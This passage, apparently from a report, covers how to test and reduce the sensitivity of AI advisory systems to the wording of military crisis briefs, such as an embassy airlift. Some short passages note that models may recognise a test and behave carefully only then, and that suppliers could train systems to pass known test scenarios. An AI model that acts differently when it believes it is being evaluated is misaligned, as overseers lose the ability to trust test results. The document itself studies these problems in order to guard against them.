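Very large tests raise a different problem, because almost any change of wording has some effect and a large enough test will detect it. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" It answered yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they put dots after the initials. With 168,700 answers to each question, chance could not account for the difference. One description of the second question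 also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole shift.

Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing a new wording with a set of harmless paraphrases. The test measures how far the new wording's result is from the nearest paraphrase's, and the gap counts as a difference only if it is large enough. If five paraphrases of the airlift brief gave between 72% and 84% support for flying, the urgent version's 85% would be unremarkable, but the loss version's 30% would stand out. An erratic system could pass this test too easily, because if paraphrases moved its advice between 20% and 90%, any frame would look normal. The office therefore also needs to limit how much the advice can vary between paraphrases.

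### When a test finds no reversals

Direct reversals are rare enough that a test may find none. Suppose a system answers one matched pair for each of 300 independent scenarios and never reverses. If the true reversal rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. More precisely, the upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate p that satisfies

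(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.99%

The rule of three gives a convenient approximation, which is three divided by the number of scenarios. Medical researchers use it for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

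To lower the limit to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 scenarios without a reversal. One reversal in 300 scenarios would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule works only if the scenarios are independent. Three hundred airlifts that differed only in the name of the city, for example, would be closer to one scenario than to 300. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no direct reversals across the 240 scenarios of FRAMEBENCH-HPS, each tested at four probabilities of success. Treating every combination of scenario and probability as a separate test would give 960 tests and a limit of 0.3%. But the four versions of each scenario share one story, so a safer estimate is that fewer than about 1.25% of such scenarios would produce a reversal at any of the four probabilities.

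### Free text or multiple choice

Fixed options make answers easy to compare. According to the nuclear benchmark, they also resemble part of real staff work, because planners often prepare several courses of action for a commander to choose from. But a fixed list can exclude the advice a system would otherwise give. When the benchmark's researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, while the original list offered only cooperation or refusal.

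A recommendation about the airlift may also be conditional, such as "Fly if the second road is still open at midnight." Forcing that answer into a yes or no would hide the condition, which is a useful part of the advice. A free-text test keeps the condition but requires a way to decide whether two answers differ in substance.

In 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues used BERTScore to compare free-text crisis advice. BERTScore represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers that reflects its context, matches it with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the similarities. The researchers subtracted the result from 1, so identical texts scored 0 and unrelated texts scored about 1.

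The researchers checked the score by having GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter the answers. The average score was 0.08 when the model replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the wording as similar as possible. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed.

The most inconsistent answers to the Taiwan Strait crisis scored far higher. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. Both involved turning to the United Nations, but one called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other called for spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannon against militia boats.

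The score measures how much answers differ in overall meaning, not whether they recommend different decisions. "Fly tonight" and "do not fly tonight" share most of their words and could score as fairly similar, while two long arguments for the same airlift could score as very different. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that adding one irrelevant sentence raised the score, especially for short answers.

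The detailed results do not fully support the abstract's statement that rewording can change answers more than sampling does. Rewording that kept the whole meaning produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and less for GPT-4. Sampling at the default temperature of 1 produced significantly more inconsistency than rewording. Prompts that changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role had a larger effect, but they also added facts. The study therefore does not show that rewording changes answers more than sampling does in ordinary use.

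*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a general method for formally testing whether two prompts produce different answers, using similarity scores from several answers to each. With 20 answers to each airlift brief, the office would calculate 190 similarities among the gain answers and 400 between gain and loss answers, then measure how much the two sets differ. It would then repeatedly shuffle all 40 answers into two random groups and redo the calculation. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the wording has probably changed the advice. Rauba and colleagues stress that a result that is not significant means only that the test detected no shift in meaning.

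Automatic comparison remains unreliable for short answers. Among the question-answering failures that Cho and colleagues judged to be false alarms, 31% occurred because the software treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different answers. Human reviewers can also disagree. Two specialists reviewed the 40 alternatives that models proposed in the nuclear benchmark. At least one specialist matched the proposal to the model's usual choice in 28 cases, but both did so in only 20.

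The best way to test an advisory system is probably to collect the free-text advice that staff will actually read, then have people who do not know which frame was used sort it into "fly", "do not fly", "too close to call" and "depends on a condition". At least two people should sort each answer, and the office should report how often they disagree. Similarity scores can help find cases where the recommendation stayed the same but the reasons changed. A separate multiple-choice test can cover more scenarios with less effort.

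### What testing cannot settle

An invented scenario is usually tidier than a real brief, with plainly stated odds, no irrelevant paragraphs and no contradictory reports. Where security rules allow, an office could instead adapt old briefs from its own files. It could also give the airlift's fact list to 20 officers and ask each to write a prompt in their own words. The spread of advice across those prompts would show how much ordinary drafting matters, which a test using deliberately designed frames cannot show.

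A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Several models would advise on a nuclear strike only when the prompt called it an academic game, so the apparent purpose of a prompt can affect the answer. Comparing matched versions of a prompt offers some protection, because a model that treats both as exercises may still respond to the difference between them. But if the model recognises the pattern of a framing test, it could be careful only during the test. Test briefs should look like ordinary work, and the office could place some of them among real requests, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on the answers.

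Test results also go out of date when a model or its instructions change. Cho and colleagues suggest running metamorphic tests automatically after each change to see whether the failure rate rises. The office should keep some scenarios secret, since a supplier could otherwise train a system to pass them without making it less sensitive to framing in other scenarios.

Even a stable system can be wrong. In about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the model passed even though its answer to the original question did not match the recorded correct answer. Metamorphic testing cannot detect an error that the model repeats under every wording. For the airlift, the model might consistently overestimate how well aircraft can land under fire.

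Statistics cannot determine the tolerance either, and the nuclear benchmark does not set an acceptable level of consistency. Researchers have instead based margins on judgements about consequences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered in that study were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. For back pain, some researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because that is roughly the point at which patients begin to say that they feel slightly better.

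For military advice, the officials who will answer for the decisions should set the acceptable margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a supplier, or an office under pressure to approve a system, could choose a margin that the system happens to meet. It may help officials to consider how many recommendations a given margin would affect. If a headquarters asks 50 evacuation questions a year, a shift of 10 percentage points means a change in drafting habits could alter about five recommendations.

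## What reduces framing sensitivity

When a system fails a framing test, its operator can rewrite prompts before the model reads them, alter the model, or change what the decision-maker sees. Rewriting prompts has the best evidence, most of which concerns statements of probability.

### Rewriting the prompt

Canonicalization converts every version of an input into one standard form before the model advises. Zhang and colleagues did this by replacing the sentence that gave one probability with a sentence that gave both. Applied to the airlift, it would work like this:

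| What the drafter writes | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| "There is an 80% chance that the airlift will succeed. What should we do?" | "The probability that the airlift will succeed is 80%; the probability that it will not succeed is 20%. What should we do?" |
| "There is a 20% chance that the airlift will not succeed. What should we do?" | The same text |

They compared this with a "frame-robust" instruction, which left the prompt unchanged but asked the model to work out both probabilities first and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. They tested both treatments on the three models and 32 conversational scenarios from their repeated runs.

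| Treatment | Category changes | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Frame-robust instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalization | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% is about the same as the models' same-frame disagreement of 7.1%, as expected, because canonicalization made the two prompts identical, leaving only variation between runs. The result doesn't show that giving both figures is better than always giving the success rate alone, which would also have made the prompts identical. It also doesn't show whether the standard wording produces advice closer to the success-worded answer or the failure-worded one. The standard sentence mentions success first, so a tester should also try the reverse order.

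The instruction probably had less effect because the one-sided sentence was still in the prompt. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, similarly found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that rephrasing statements as questions reduced "agreement bias" by 24%.

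Canonicalization needs no retraining, but it needs a reliable converter. Zhang and colleagues knew the probability behind every prompt and could fill in a template. A working system would have to find the probability in an officer's prose and work out what it refers to. If the 80% is the chance of getting everybody out, the other 20% includes flights that rescue half the embassy staff, and a converter's output of "a 20% chance of rescuing nobody" would be false. Showing the officer the rewritten text before the model answers would let the officer catch some of these errors.

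### Asking the model to consider the other wording

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has models help reduce their own framing sensitivity. The model answers a question, rephrases the question in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

The method was tested on eight fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, it cut the difference in bias between positively and negatively worded questions by 92% on average.

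That figure may not apply to crisis advice. The BBQ questions in this test left out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer was always "unknown". A model that only became more cautious would have looked both fairer and more consistent. In an evacuation, the same caution could keep the aircraft on the ground.

It is also unclear how much the opposite wording contributes. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to revise its answer, with no guideline or second wording, reduced the gap on questions about race from 6.0 points to 1.0, and the full method reduced it to 0.8. On questions about gender, however, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

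### Changing the model's internal numbers

VALIGN, the method that Hwang and colleagues developed alongside the FRAGILE benchmark, adjusts a model's internal numbers as it processes a prompt. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model which values it uses to make decisions, and record its internal numbers about two-thirds of the way through its layers. These give a direction, w, that stands for the model's stated values.
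2. Compare the internal numbers for framed and original versions of many scenarios. Find the four directions in which changes of time horizon and vividness move them most.
3. When a new prompt arrives, add an instruction to decide by core values, push the internal numbers along w, and remove whatever lies along the four framing directions.

If h is the list of internal numbers, α the strength of the push and v₁ to v₄ the framing directions, the last step computes

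h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − sum of (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, and framing changed only the first. The final operation would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5), deleting the whole first number, including any part that reflected a relevant fact.

The table shows how often the framed versions changed the models' answers. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's message.

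| Treatment | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to judge objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Value instruction in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that simpler fixes make framing effects worse. Telling the models to judge objectively, having them reason step by step, and using an earlier method of adjusting their internal numbers all raised the flip rate. But with two options, a rate near 50% is what one would expect if the new answers were unrelated to the old ones. The researchers note that the prompt-based treatments also shifted the models' base answers, so the treatment rather than the frame may have caused some of these flips. They also limited the step-by-step answers to 150 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

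A general instruction in the system prompt to decide by core values helped Qwen almost as much as the whole of VALIGN. Its position mattered, since the same kind of instruction at the start or end of the user's prompt made flips slightly more frequent for Llama and Mistral.

VALIGN also raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On medical triage questions, it raised the accuracy of all three models' answers to framed prompts. On questions about conflicting social roles, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 percentage points under value-tinted narration and raised Qwen's by 16.5 points under temporal framing. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced flips from 86.1% to 38.2%, which is still higher than the 8B model's rate without VALIGN. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most customers of closed models don't have.

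### Training on several wordings

Developers can also train a model to answer consistently across different wordings of a question. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model in 4 to 15 templates and took the answer it gave under more than half of them. They then trained the model to give that answer under every template, and to bring its less confident responses closer to its confident ones. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

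For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average agreement between templates rose from 67% to 78% across 11 sets of language questions, and the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 48 to 56. But accuracy did not always improve with agreement. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while the F1 score fell from 11 to 10. The majority answers on that test were often wrong, and the training reinforced them.

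Majority voting works poorly for gain and loss frames. With one success-worded and one failure-worded prompt, the two answers form a majority only when they already match, so the training would skip every case in which framing had changed the advice. Adding more wordings would break the ties, but whoever chose the wordings would then influence which answer won.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes bias-augmented consistency training, in which the developer records a model's answer to a clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's own opinion. A related method trains the model to produce similar internal activations for both prompts.

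Consistency training depends on the model's answer to the clean prompt being good. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made a model's existing misalignment worse. The method also depends on knowing which prompt is clean. With sycophancy, the developer can get a clean prompt by deleting the user's opinion, but neither "80% chance of success" nor "20% chance of not succeeding" is a clean version of the other.

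### Showing decision-makers both frames

An operator who cannot alter the model can still ask it the same question in several wordings and show the commander how the answers differ. The display needs some care because a model's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. In the invented results from the testing example, a system recommends flying in 80% of runs with success wording and 30% with failure wording. If the operator ran each version three times, the six answers would not all agree 98% of the time. But a harmless paraphrase that lowered support only to 75% would also produce a disagreement 78% of the time. If a warning appeared whenever any two answers differed, commanders would soon ignore it.

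Counts for each wording would be more useful, such as "Fly: 8 of 10 runs with the success rate, 3 of 10 with the failure rate". A difference that large suggests that the brief leaves something unsettled, perhaps how much risk to the aircrew is acceptable. Getting these counts takes 20 runs instead of one, plus the commander's time.

No one appears to have published a test of whether such a display improves decisions. The closest evidence comes from human experiments that did not involve AI. In Mandel's experiment, stating both the number saved and the number lost removed the framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman's participants stopped choosing the worse pair of gambles once they saw the combined outcomes. A staff paper that sets out the joint consequences of two related plans could help in the same way.

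Loss wording still had a small effect on Mayiwar's participants, who saw both frames, so showing people both does not fully remove the framing effect. But the participants rated the two versions separately, and officials who saw them side by side might notice that the facts were the same.

There is less evidence that urging people to think harder reduces framing effects. The more reflective students in Reyna and colleagues' experiment were no less susceptible to framing, and McKenzie and colleagues note that hearing the arguments for invariance hardly changes people's minds. For both people and models, changing the description seems more likely to work than telling the reader to be careful with it.

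### Leaving the final step to a formula

Officials could also set the values themselves, have planners supply the probabilities, and let a formula combine them. Suppose the government gives a score of 100 to getting everyone out tonight, 0 to a failed airlift and 70 to waiting for daylight. With the planners' estimate,

value of flying = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

This is higher than 70, so the formula favours flying. A drafter who writes "20% chance of not succeeding" gets the same result. The scores don't have to be proportional to the number of people saved, so the government can still be as cautious as it likes.

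The wording of a question can still affect the scores officials give. An official might give waiting a lower score when asked about the danger to embassy staff than when asked about the danger that waiting spares the aircrew. The staff collecting the scores could ask for each one both ways and settle any difference before a crisis, when there is time to argue. Somebody also has to notice when a score goes out of date. If the embassy has less food than it reported, for example, waiting is no longer worth 70.

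A language model could still find the probabilities in the reports, point out consequences that nobody has scored, and explain the result. Chun and Elkins found that hardship stories hardly affected decisions under written rules, which is encouraging, but scoring a possible evacuation takes much more judgement.

### When there is no obvious neutral version

Probabilities are easy to put in a standard form because the chance of success determines the chance of failure, so a program can state both without judging which matters more. There is no similar rule for standardizing a sentence about a threat or a value.

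Hwang and colleagues use their original scenario about "a post with harmful ideology" as the baseline for their rewrites. But "harmful" is already a judgement, and someone who cared mainly about free expression would not accept it as neutral.

The design of VALIGN reflects the same difficulty. Its second step finds directions for time horizon and vividness but none for value-tinted narration. The only measures against value-tinted narration are the value instruction and the push along w. With VALIGN applied, Mistral and Qwen still changed their answers in about a third of the value-tinted cases.

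Threat wording is sometimes easier because it often stands in for facts that the drafter could state. An officer might write, "Hostile forces are bearing down on our embassy and every minute counts." A standard form could ask for distance, timing and the source of any assessment:

"Hostile forces are 5 km from the embassy and could reach it within two days. The airfield closes at 04:00. The drafter considers the situation urgent."

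The last sentence keeps the officer's view but labels it as opinion. That view could still influence the model, so the operator would need to test the advice with and without it.

This approach stops working when the dispute is about facts or values. Payne's two accounts of the border dispute, for example, differed on whether the occupied land was rightfully State A's. State A's lawyers might say that even a neutral-sounding description, such as "Both states claim the land", undermines their case. Somebody with the authority to speak for the government has to choose the standard wording, and the choice should be on record so that others can challenge it. For value-laden briefs, it may be better to give the model each side's description and ask how its recommendation depends on them than to search for a single neutral text.

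### Consistently wrong, or no longer listening

The main objection to all these remedies is that they can make advice consistent without making it correct. Suppose flying is the better choice, and a system recommends it to the half of drafters who give the success rate but not to the others. Canonicalization improves the advice if it makes the system recommend flying to everyone, but if it makes the system tell everyone to wait, the half who were getting good advice lose it. A consistency score would be equally high in both cases.

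An operator therefore has to check the advice that a standard form produces before adopting the form. The check is simple where officials have agreed on a decision rule. Otherwise, experts could judge the recommendations on a sample of cases without knowing which wording produced them. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistent the advice was but not whether it was right, so their result cannot replace this check.

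Making a model resist the user's wording can also make it resist evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) asked models factual questions, then added a suggestion that contradicted their original answer. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time.

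Instructions against sycophancy produced the same trade-off within a single model. The more they reduced deference to the user, the more they tended to reduce updating on reliable sources. The correlation was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for open models, where the researchers also tried adjusting internal numbers. The questions were factual, so these figures do not measure framing, but they make it plausible that a model trained or instructed to discount alarm would also discount a patrol's accurate report that a road had closed.

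Canonicalization doesn't change how the model responds to evidence, but it can remove evidence from the prompt, such as the private doubts that an officer may reveal by giving the failure rate. One solution would be to use two stages, where the first reads the original message and asks the officer about anything the wording hints at. The second would then give advice from the standardized brief, with the officer's answer added as a fact. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the officer could at least compare the original message with the brief to see what the converter had left out, whereas a change inside the model is much harder to inspect.
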